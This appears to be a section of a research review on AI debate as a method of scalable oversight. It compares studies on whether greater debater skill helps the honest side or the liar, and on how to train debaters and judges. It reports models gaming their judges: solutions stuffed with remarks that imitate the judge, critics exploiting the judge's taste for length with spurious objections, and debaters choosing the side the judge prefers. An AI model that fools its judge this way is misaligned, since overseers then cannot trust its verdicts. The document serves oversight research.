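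## Does added skill help the honest side more than the dishonest side?

As honest debaters make fewer mistakes, verdicts will improve only if the dishonest side's progress doesn't cancel the honest side's. The same model argues both sides, so as it learns to miss less evidence, it also learns to tell better lies. For example, if an honest debater learns to quote the line in which a character takes the money, a dishonest one can learn to expect that quotation and open by arguing that the character was only keeping the money safe. The judge may then still pick the wrong answer, even though the honest side has made one fewer mistake.

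### A rating for each side

Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn results into a number for each player's strength. In their version, a debater wins when the judge picks its answer. The rating therefore measures persuasiveness, and researchers can calculate it without knowing which answers are correct. To see whether the truth gives a debater an advantage, Khan and colleagues then used the answer key and gave each debater two more ratings. E_C is its rating when it defends correct answers, and E_I is its rating when it defends incorrect ones. The formula predicts how often an honest debater rated E_C will beat a dishonest one rated E_I:

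honest side's win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C) / 400))

If the two ratings are equal, the honest side wins half its debates. With a 100-point advantage, it wins 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) of them, or about 64%. With a 200-point advantage, it wins 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. In self-play, the same model has both ratings, and the honest side's win rate is the judge's accuracy.

The table starts with a model that has a 100-point honest advantage and shows three ways in which it might improve.

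| What happens | E_C | E_I | Honest advantage | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0 | 100 | 64% |
| Both sides gain 150 | 250 | 150 | 100 | 64% |
| Honest side gains 150, dishonest side 50 | 250 | 50 | 200 | 76% |
| Honest side gains 50, dishonest side 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 50% |

In the second row, the model has become a much better debater. It would beat its older self about 69% of the time, averaged over both sides, yet the judge is wrong exactly as often as before. In the last row, the honest debater has improved, but the judge does no better than chance.

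The formula has two weaknesses as a test of whether honest mistakes will fade. First, it treats all questions alike, but a 76% win rate could come from a model that always wins on 76 questions out of 100 and always loses on the other 24 because it can't refute their false answers. More skill might not help with those 24. Second, a rating reflects everything that sways a judge, including factors unrelated to mistakes, such as the length of an argument. The forecast depends on a growing honest advantage, but that growth could have causes other than fewer mistakes.

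### The 2024 tournament

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some debaters used their first draft. Others used the best of up to 32 drafts, rewrote their argument after a critic model had commented on it, or did both. The model that picked the best draft had not read the story, so using its picks roughly imitated training against a judge.

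The researchers ran 40 matches over four rounds, pairing debaters with similar records, rather than the 190 needed to play every debater against every other. In each match, the debaters took turns defending each answer to 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. In the main comparison, both sides used GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 drafts. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time, which corresponds to an honest advantage of about 200 rating points. It was right 48% of the time with only the question and the two answers, and 92.5% when it could read the story.

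Judge accuracy also rose with debater skill when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. But stronger judges responded more to differences between debaters, and added skill helps either side less when the judge can't tell a good argument from a mediocre one. In one match, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 32 drafts faced GPT-3.5-Turbo with the best of eight. The stronger debater won 82% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged and 70% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. By the formula, the two debaters were about 262 points apart with the first judge and 144 with the second.

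In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, and with GPT-4-Turbo in both roles it was right only 54% of the time. Consultants defend the wrong answer in half of the sessions, so if they always convinced the judge, its accuracy would fall to exactly 50%. Greater persuasiveness doesn't have to push accuracy toward 50% in debate, because only one of the two debaters can convince the judge. Khan and colleagues used the same models and the same kinds of optimization in both arrangements, so the opposite trends are good evidence that having an opponent makes persuasive skill useful to the judge.

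### Human judges and weaker debaters

Khan and colleagues tested human judges with weaker debaters, collecting 519 judgments on 32 questions from debates and consultancies with two low-rated models. On a scale where plain Claude 2.1 is zero, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141, Claude 2.1 with the best of four drafts 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the best of 16 drafts −60.

People were less accurate in debates between the weaker models than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy on finished transcripts ranged from 86% to 92%. Each experiment used different questions, but harder questions alone are unlikely to explain a result below that range.

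Human judges were about equally accurate with the two weaker models, Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo, although Claude was rated 139 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo and only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. The evidence that human judges benefit from stronger debaters therefore comes from one comparison, between GPT-4 models and two weaker ones, and doesn't show accuracy rising steadily with rating.

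### Extra rounds and mismatched judges

Longer debates give a skilled honest debater more chances to expose a lie, but the extra rounds that Khan and colleagues tried didn't help model judges and made weaker ones worse. In consultancy, accuracy improved with more rounds, possibly because the judge's repeated questions made it less likely to agree with the consultant.

Missed quotations may not fully explain why longer debates didn't help. GPT-4-Turbo rated how convincing each draft was when paired with a placeholder reply from the opponent. In later rounds, its ratings rose for the honest debater and fell for the dishonest one. The honest side seems to have grown stronger as the debate continued, but the judges who read the real exchange didn't become more accurate. Weaker judges may have had trouble weighing a longer transcript.

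More recent evidence points the other way for weak judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with the judge's verdict as the reward, and tested letting the generator answer its critic before the judge decided. This extra turn did not help with their standard judge. With a judge too weak to solve the problems on its own, it raised the model's accuracy almost to the level reached under the standard judge without the extra turn. The critic could easily sway the weak judge, so a generator with a correct solution could benefit from replying. The weak judge's verdicts still became less reliable during training at about the same rate, and the researchers describe the result as only tentatively positive.

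Khan and colleagues also had a base version of GPT-4 choose the drafts while GPT-4-Turbo continued to judge. The judge was less accurate than when GPT-4-Turbo did both, and accuracy rose less clearly with debater skill. Part of the gain in the tournament therefore came from fitting arguments to a particular judge's preferences. If a developer optimizes debaters against a model and then shows the debates to people, the honest side may gain less than expected from the ratings.

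### Ratings on a wider range of tasks

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues repeated the rating exercise on nine tasks, with five debaters ranging from the small open model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro using the best of four drafts. They treated each debater as two players, one defending correct answers and one defending incorrect ones. Their formula divides the rating difference by 500 instead of the 400 used in chess, so a 100-point advantage means a 61% win rate. Their ratings therefore aren't directly comparable with those of Khan and colleagues.

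All five debaters did better when defending the correct answer. On tasks with a hidden article, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with overall skill, and stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. On tasks where the judge could see everything, the advantage showed no clear trend. Choosing the best of four drafts raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without making the judge significantly more accurate. This resembles the second row of the table above, where both sides gain equally.

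The study could easily have missed a modest trend, because it spread 512 pairings, about 50 for each pair of debaters, over nine tasks. The debaters also gave only opening statements, so the ratings don't capture skill in answering an opponent. Still, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had hoped for a stronger effect on accuracy, and they suspect that the earlier result doesn't generalize reliably beyond the short stories where Khan and colleagues found it.

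### Rating debaters against the judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the contest between debaters and judges changes as each becomes more capable. They measured general ability by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and rated models separately as judges and as debaters.

On TruthfulQA, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat. Results were similar on the QuALITY stories and the ProntoQA logic puzzles. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, both ratings were mostly flat.

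Engels and colleagues expected the flat line for debaters, since a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent. If the judge wins by picking the correct answer, as their set-up suggests, more capable debaters neither helped nor harmed the judge, and added skill helped both sides about equally. That fits poorly with Khan and colleagues' finding that accuracy rose with debater skill on the same collection of stories. But the two studies measured skill differently. Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings, which can rise without a model getting better at finding quotations, while Khan and colleagues' 2024 tournament rated models on their success in debate.

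Engels and colleagues see the result as promising because a judge could keep improving without catching up with ever more persuasive debaters. They also estimated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for their three other oversight games.

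Their method can't show whether the honest side gains more than the dishonest side, because it doesn't rate the two separately. They acknowledge that debaters may argue some positions better than others, regardless of which are true, but they don't address this problem.

### What the debater believes

One possible source of the honest advantage is that the honest debater usually believes what it says. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (October 2025) tested this on questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, each of 300 questions five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped every question where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku,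 as the judge.

Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same debater on the same question, it tended to rate the one that went against the debater's belief higher, particularly on clarity and relevance. Either the persuasive advantage doesn't come from better writing, or the two judging models apply different criteria.

The study can't show that honest debaters win, since its questions have no correct answers. It does give a reason to expect that their advantage depends on the model's knowledge, because when the model is mistaken, the dishonest copy benefits from arguing for the side that matches the model's beliefs.

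An earlier test by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues is consistent with this. One debater defended the answer the model would have chosen on its own, and its opponent defended the other answer. The model's choice was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article and 84% of text questions without one. Judges were more accurate when that choice was correct, though the questions a strong model gets wrong are probably also harder to judge.

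More capable models should hold fewer false beliefs, which would increase the honest side's advantage on average. But the advantage would be smallest, and perhaps reversed, on the questions the models still get wrong, which are where supervisors most need help.

Skill at persuasion may also lead debaters to argue against their beliefs. In another part of the 2025 study, the researchers described the judge as likely to disagree with the model, then let the model choose its side. Models tended to choose the side the judge would prefer.

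### Code and logic in 2026

The experiments by Elasky and colleagues do not force debaters to lie, because the critic can agree with the proposed answer if it thinks the answer is right. A more skilled critic helps the honest side mainly by recognizing wrong answers and arguing against them. Skill can still help the dishonest side, since a strong proposer may defend a wrong answer well, and a skilled but mistaken critic may persuade the judge to reject a right one.

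Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of answers deserving the verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 penalizes judges that approve everything. If 70% of the proposed answers are right and a judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 70% but its macro-F1 is about 41%.

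The table shows how often each model solved the problems on its own, how many macro-F1 points debate added over consultancy, and how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct. The checking rates come from a review of transcripts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate | Judge checks (consultancy / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
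| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

The small differences in the last two pairings are well within what chance would produce. The debater's lead over the judge at solving problems doesn't explain why debate failed there. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B each led their judges by about nine points, yet debate helped only one of the judges. It also doesn't matter much that checking an answer is easier than producing one, since the debater model was better at checking answers than at solving the problems in all five pairings.

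The critic's lead over the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones did separate the successful pairings from the unsuccessful ones. In the three successful pairings, the judge came within three points of the critic's macro-F1 after reading its critiques. In the other two, the critic scored slightly below the judge or less than one point above it.

The gains went mostly to honest critics. In the successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and they rejected right answers about as often. On these tasks, honest criticism helped judges more than dishonest attacks on correct solutions misled them.

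Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one success in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same experiments. A program had to build a tree (a branching network of points) whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge was told the correct minimum and given an input that would fail, a total of three for three points, where the minimum is five. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the input through the program and rejected the answer.

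In a second case, the honest critic correctly pointed out that a program by gpt-oss-120B failed at zero, though it worked for every positive whole number. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for zero, and confidently dismissed the objection. A more skilled critic could hardly have helped, because this one had already named the exact input that broke the program.

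Elasky and colleagues interpret the split as a sign that debate helps once the judge is capable enough. Their least capable judges checked less and made more reasoning errors when they did check. But the study had only five pairings, and the three successful ones were also the most capable overall, so the researchers can't fully separate the critic's advantage from general capability. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B also fell from 14 points to 7.3 under a simpler prompt, mostly because the judge did better in consultancy.

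### From the models of 2023 and 2024 to those of 2026

The 2024 tournament covered a narrow range of skill by today's standards. Its trend is weak evidence about debaters far stronger than GPT-4-Turbo, and even within the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving with extra drafts after about 16. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at any game has a ceiling, beyond which greater ability adds nothing because the player already does everything useful.

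In hidden-text debate over a short story, an honest debater may have little left to gain from reading more carefully once it can reliably find the best quotations. The dishonest debater might keep improving by finding subtler misreadings. The honest advantage could then grow while models learn to search the story and shrink afterwards, and tests on 2023 and 2024 models would not have revealed this reversal. But the text also limits what a liar can plausibly claim, so it isn't clear that dishonest debaters have much more room to improve.

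Weak dishonest debaters are another reason for caution. Khan and colleagues advise against measuring improvements to debaters by judge accuracy alone, since a dishonest debater that always concedes would make the judge perfectly accurate. Some concessions remained in their experiments, and models trained to win could behave quite differently.

The disappointing results of 2024 may be just as dated. Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4 debate general-knowledge questions with Claude 2, a weaker model that could see the same questions, as the judge. Debate did not improve on the judge answering alone. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments and suggested trying again with the next generation of models. The successes of 2026 are consistent with this, since they came with much stronger judges on tasks where the judges could see everything. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues likewise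 found that Gemma 7B was more accurate answering alone than after reading a debate, so the flat trend they found on visible tasks may partly reflect judges that couldn't make use of better arguments.

Human judges are a harder case because developers can't upgrade them as they upgrade model judges. Lay people who judged Claude Opus 4.5's debates in 2026 were 57.6% accurate, an honest advantage of only 53 points under the Elo formula. People achieved 88% accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo in 2024, an advantage of about 346 points. The two experiments differed too much in design to prove that stronger models help liars more.

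A direct test of the forecast would require something like the 2024 tournament with current models, separate ratings for the honest and dishonest sides, and human judges. The proposer and critic experiments can't provide those ratings because they let the critic choose its side. The new tournament would also need dishonest debaters that try hard to win, and questions from several fields, since the clearest evidence that skill favors the truth comes from debates about short science fiction stories.

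## What follows for training debaters and for the rules of debate

Each explanation of wrong verdicts leads to different advice. If honest debaters lose because they miss evidence, it makes sense to train debaters and give them room to present what they find. If they lose because dishonest debaters are skilled, it makes more sense to adopt rules that make a false case hard to sustain and to have honest debaters practice against good liars. If the judge is at fault, the options include training judges, making them wait before deciding, or asking several of them. A remedy for one problem can make another worse. Longer speeches let an honest debater explain a subtle error, but they also help any debater whose judge is impressed by length.

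### Cheap ways to improve a debater

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on arguments people wrote in the 2023 debates. The fine-tuned model's rating was between those of ordinary GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.0. GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't take in a whole story, so the researchers truncated the stories. The model may therefore have learned to imitate people quoting passages that weren't in its input.

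They also tried putting transcripts of past debates into Claude 2.1's prompt, with the winner marked. Its rating rose slightly with eight transcripts, but with 32 it was lower than with no transcripts. The transcripts didn't include the stories, so the model could see how winners wrote but not how they had searched the stories.

Choosing the best of eight drafts raised the rating far more than either number of examples did. For the same number of model calls, writing many drafts also worked better than writing a few and revising them after criticism. But best-of-N can only select from the drafts the model writes. If none of them quotes the decisive passage, the preference model can't supply it, and without access to the story, it can't detect the omission.

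### Training a model to win

Training can change what a debater writes in the first place. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan described an early attempt on the same collection of stories, which did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, got a better result with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They trained it in hidden-text debates as follows:

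1. They fine-tuned the model on transcripts of the human debates from 2023 and the GPT-4 debates from 2024.
2. Two copies then debated a question, each with an assigned answer. Whenever it was the turn of the copy they were training, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each.
3. At the end of every branch, a judge model gave its probability for that copy's answer. A speech's score was the average over the branches that followed from it.
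4. They trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring speech of each pair, and to prefer it more strongly when the scores were further apart.
5. They repeated the process with the improved model.

This is a form of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between its own outputs. Each of the two training rounds added 7,512 comparisons from 1,252 questions. The reward was the judge's confidence, so the debaters never learned which answers were correct.

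The trained model won 82.5% of its contests against the version from step 1. When it debated itself on 433 new questions, the judge was right four percentage points more often than with the earlier version, a small but highly statistically significant gain. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such gain.

Under the rating formula used in the 2024 tournament, a debater that wins 82.5% of its contests leads its opponent by about 270 points. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, the honest side's advantage grew by only about 40 points. The comparison is approximate because Arnesen and colleagues decided each contest on a pair of debates with the sides swapped, but most of the added skill seems to have helped both sides equally.

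After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The trained consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech came from their first. The debaters' new skills also worked on a judge they hadn't trained against, an untrained GPT-4o. Their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters were learning to argue in ways that judges in general find useful, while the consultants were learning the quirks of one judge.

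Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that the debaters had learned to refute each other. They tested a format in which the judge read speeches for both answers but neither speaker could see the other's. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in debates. The judge was also as accurate after one-round debates, which leave no chance to reply, as after two-round debates. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other or their refutations didn't help the judge.

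### Training in 2026

Recent experiments train models to solve problems and criticize solutions, without assigning them sides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained one model in both roles on mathematics problems. At its peak, it solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for a model trained to convince the same judge with no critic and 77.3% for one trained with an automatic answer checker. More importantly, its accuracy stayed near that peak as training continued. The model trained without a critic became less accurate as it learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge.

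The critic's training went less well. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to raise trivial objections to the wording of the problem. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. It soon almost stopped doing so, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution.

The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. When the researchers set no word limit, its critiques grew longer until it was winning on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it sometimes left the critic without enough space to explain a subtle error. A rule that protects a weak judge can therefore make an honest debater lose for lack of space, a loss usually blamed on the debater.

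Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compare their experiment with that of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Solutions became more accurate in both experiments, but in the one by Wells and colleagues the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Carro and colleagues conclude from the two studies that debate training is promising but that stopping debaters from exploiting the judge remains unsolved.

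### Whether training should target evidence

Poor use of evidence was the most common honest mistake in both hidden-text error counts, so developers might train debaters specifically to find the right passage. Arnesen and colleagues' results support this. Their debaters quoted more without being told to, and the judge became more accurate, although rebuttals seemed to make no difference. Khan and colleagues' finding that judges did best when debaters could only quote also supports it.

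However, Arnesen and colleagues counted quoted words and didn't measure whether those words settled the question. A reward for quoting would encourage debaters to quote more, but not necessarily better, and a dishonest debater can quote too. When developers know the correct answers, they could show a new judge only the honest debater's quotations and reward that debater if the quotations are enough to settle the question. When they don't, they have to rely on the judge's verdict, which means also rewarding anything else that sways the judge.

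When the judge can see the whole problem, convincing the judge may be harder for a critic than finding the evidence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic on fixed solutions with the correct answers available. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the true verdict, whether by attacking the solution or defending it, it improved slowly. They suggest that the judge may be stubborn or its feedback too noisy to learn from. The critic could find errors before it could convince the judge of them, so training it only to find errors would have left many wrong verdicts in place.

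### The danger of strengthening only the honest side

Training honest debaters and leaving dishonest ones as they are would be the quickest way to raise measured accuracy, but the gain might not hold against a stronger liar. Suppose developers train a model to defend correct answers against a fixed opponent that lies badly, and the judge's accuracy rises from 84% to 95%. The honest debater may have learned to present evidence well, or only to expose that opponent's habitual lies. Either way, the 95% applies only to debates against that opponent. A stronger liar may find a strategy that never came up in training, and the honest debater would first face it in a debate whose verdict matters.

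Training only the honest side also hides the danger from developers, because their measured results improve while the best dishonest strategies stay undiscovered. For this reason, Michael and colleagues advise against weakening dishonest debaters. They want debaters to explore widely enough during training that models reliably discover how to refute their own lies. They recommend hard questions from many fields, each with a plausible false answer and a full case for the truth that is too long to fit in the debate. They also want people to keep attacking the system throughout training, as both debaters and judges.

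Some evidence suggests that the opponent has to keep learning. In preliminary experiments, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that training a solver against a fixed critic worked no better than training it with no critic. They also checked whether each role was still improving by matching it against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The critic improved for about the first quarter of training and the solver for about the first 40%, with no sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. This check shows that neither role has fallen far behind, but it can't reveal a strategy that neither has tried.

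Instructing a model to deceive isn't enough to make it practice deception. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so clumsily at first and sometimes admitted it had been told to. Later in training it ignored the instructions and solved the problems correctly, because that was the easier way to win. This is good news for debate as a way to train honest models. But the solver also got little practice at defending false answers, so its later honesty is weak evidence of how a determined liar would do.

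Assigning sides, as Arnesen and colleagues did, makes the model defend false answers as often as true ones. The drawback is that developers deliberately teach the model to argue for falsehoods.

### Training the judge

Those who blame the judge can point to several cases in which training helped. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates. Training it to give only the correct answer made it as accurate a judge as Claude 2.1, a stronger model, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse. Two to four worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points but lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

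Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge before training any debaters, partly because GPT-4-Turbo without fine-tuning agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though consultants were right only half the time. Training on human verdicts made the judge more accurate and better at estimating its own reliability.

Such a judge can become outdated as debaters learn to exploit it. Michael and colleagues propose retraining it on new human verdicts as the debaters improve. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking, before any training starts, that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and that the judge verifies what the critic says. They consider false approval the worse error in training because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward.

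### When a debater says something false

In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, a debater caught in a lie loses. If a lie is always easier to expose than to defend, a debater playing perfectly will never lie under this rule. The rule also simplifies judging, because the judge needs to settle only one disputed statement.

Michael and colleagues dropped their original rule, under which a single accusation of lying could decide a debate if the judge believed it, however strong the rest of the accused side's case was. They dropped it because their honest debaters sometimes misread the story and judges couldn't always establish whether a statement was false. In some debates, the dishonest side wrongly convinced the judge that the honest side had lied. The researchers instead asked judges to estimate the probability that each answer was the official one, taking everything into account.

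How strict the rule should be depends on how often honest debaters make mistakes. Suppose judges catch the dishonest debater saying something false in 40% of debates and the honest debater in 5%. Eight of every nine debaters they catch are then dishonest, so voting against a debater who is caught is right about 89% of the time. If judges instead catch the honest debater in 20% of debates, voting this way is right only 67% of the time, which is worse than the 84% that judges in the human debates achieved by weighing everything.

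Leniency, however, lets a dishonest debater pass off a deliberate lie as a slip, and any debater can risk a lie if getting caught loses them only some of the judge's trust. A lenient judge also has to guess how often honest debaters make mistakes. The students could learn this about one another over months of debates, but a judge facing a new AI system can't. Michael and colleagues expect strictness to become more useful as debaters improve. In the meantime, they suggest letting the judge announce during a debate that any lie will count as heavily as possible, or that each side must answer every claim.

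### Another round before the verdict

Some of the losses in the human debates came from judges who decided too soon. Six of the 24 ended after one round, and two ended as soon as the judge had changed sides, before either debater could answer the judge's new reasoning. Michael and colleagues propose requiring judges to wait at least one more round in both situations, or rewarding correct answers more heavily in the scoring. If the extra round had corrected the outcome in all eight debates, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The actual gain would have been smaller, because some of those judges would still have chosen the wrong answer.

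The rule adds only a small burden, since the judge loses 0.05 points for each extra round and each debater has to write one more speech. But it doesn't solve the problem of the last word. After the opening statements, debater A always spoke before debater B, so B's final speech went unanswered however long the debate lasted. An extra round lets A reply to the claim that changed the judge's mind, but B can then make another claim. Simultaneous speeches would be fairer, though each side would still end with a speech that nobody answers.

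Evidence from models gives less reason to expect a benefit from more rounds. Adding rounds didn't make Khan and colleagues' model judges more accurate, and Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that letting the solver reply helped a very weak judge, but the replies were full of bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. On the other hand, Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds partly to stop human judges from deciding early. None of the 16 judges they surveyed usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful.

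Michael and colleagues give another reason for extra rounds. A debater who knows that the opponent may get another turn has to avoid claims that the opponent could refute. This benefit appears in the opening statements, so experiments that delete the rebuttals from finished debates can't detect it. Elasky and colleagues did not study how rebuttals affect training.

### Pooling judges and repeating debates

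Pooling several judges' verdicts can raise accuracy without further training. Khan and colleagues, who had four to eight human judgments available per question, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98% by pooling verdicts. Discarding judgments below 75% confidence was less effective. In debates that judges read as finished transcripts, it raised accuracy to 94% but left 35% of the questions unanswered.

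Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling cancels judges' mistakes or honest debaters' mistakes, and the answer affects how to spend a budget. If judges make the mistakes, showing one transcript to several people is enough. If the honest debater finds the best quotation in some debates but misses it in others, the debate itself has to be repeated, with new arguments each time.

Repeating a debate could reduce error if the outcomes are independent. Suppose the honest side wins each debate with probability 0.84, the accuracy in the human debates, and a majority vote of three debates on the same question decides the answer. The honest side wins all three with probability 0.84³, or 59.3%, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.84² × 0.16, or 33.9%. The majority is therefore right about 93% of the time, and the error rate falls from 16% to about 7%.

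Independence is a reasonable first guess for human debaters, since Michael and colleagues found that verdicts on the same question varied about as much as verdicts in general. It is much less likely for copies of one model. A model that overlooks a passage in one debate will often overlook it in the next, and a judge misled by an argument once will often be misled by it again. The table shows what happens if the honest side always loses on some share of the questions and has the same chance of winning each of the others, with the overall accuracy of a single debate fixed at 84%.

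| Questions the honest side always loses | One debate | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 84% | 91% | 95% |
| 10% | 84% | 89% | 90% |
| 16% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Repeating a debate can even do harm. If the honest side wins only 30% of debates on a question, taking the majority verdict of three debates lowers its chance of winning to about 22%, because voting favors whichever answer is already more likely to win.

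Khan and colleagues' results suggest that people share fewer blind spots than copies of a model do. If three human judges were each 88% accurate and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 96% of the time, and with five judges it would be right nearly 99% of the time. The observed majority accuracy of 95% to 98% is close to these figures. A majority vote among three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on each debate cut errors only from roughly 21% to 17%, whereas independent errors would have brought them down to about 11%. All three verdicts were on the same transcript, so the remaining errors could reflect either the judge's fixed weaknesses or arguments too poor to persuade it.

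Using different models as judges should help more than using copies of one model, provided they don't all make the same mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a group of weak models with the help of debates between stronger ones, and found that the group gave more reliable supervision when the debaters' arguments were long. However, Carro and colleagues note that researchers have often suggested panels of judges for debate but seldom tested them.

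Averaging several votes from the same judge offers little protection when a model is trained against that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues averaged eight votes from their judge on each solution, but the solver trained without a critic still learned to fool it.
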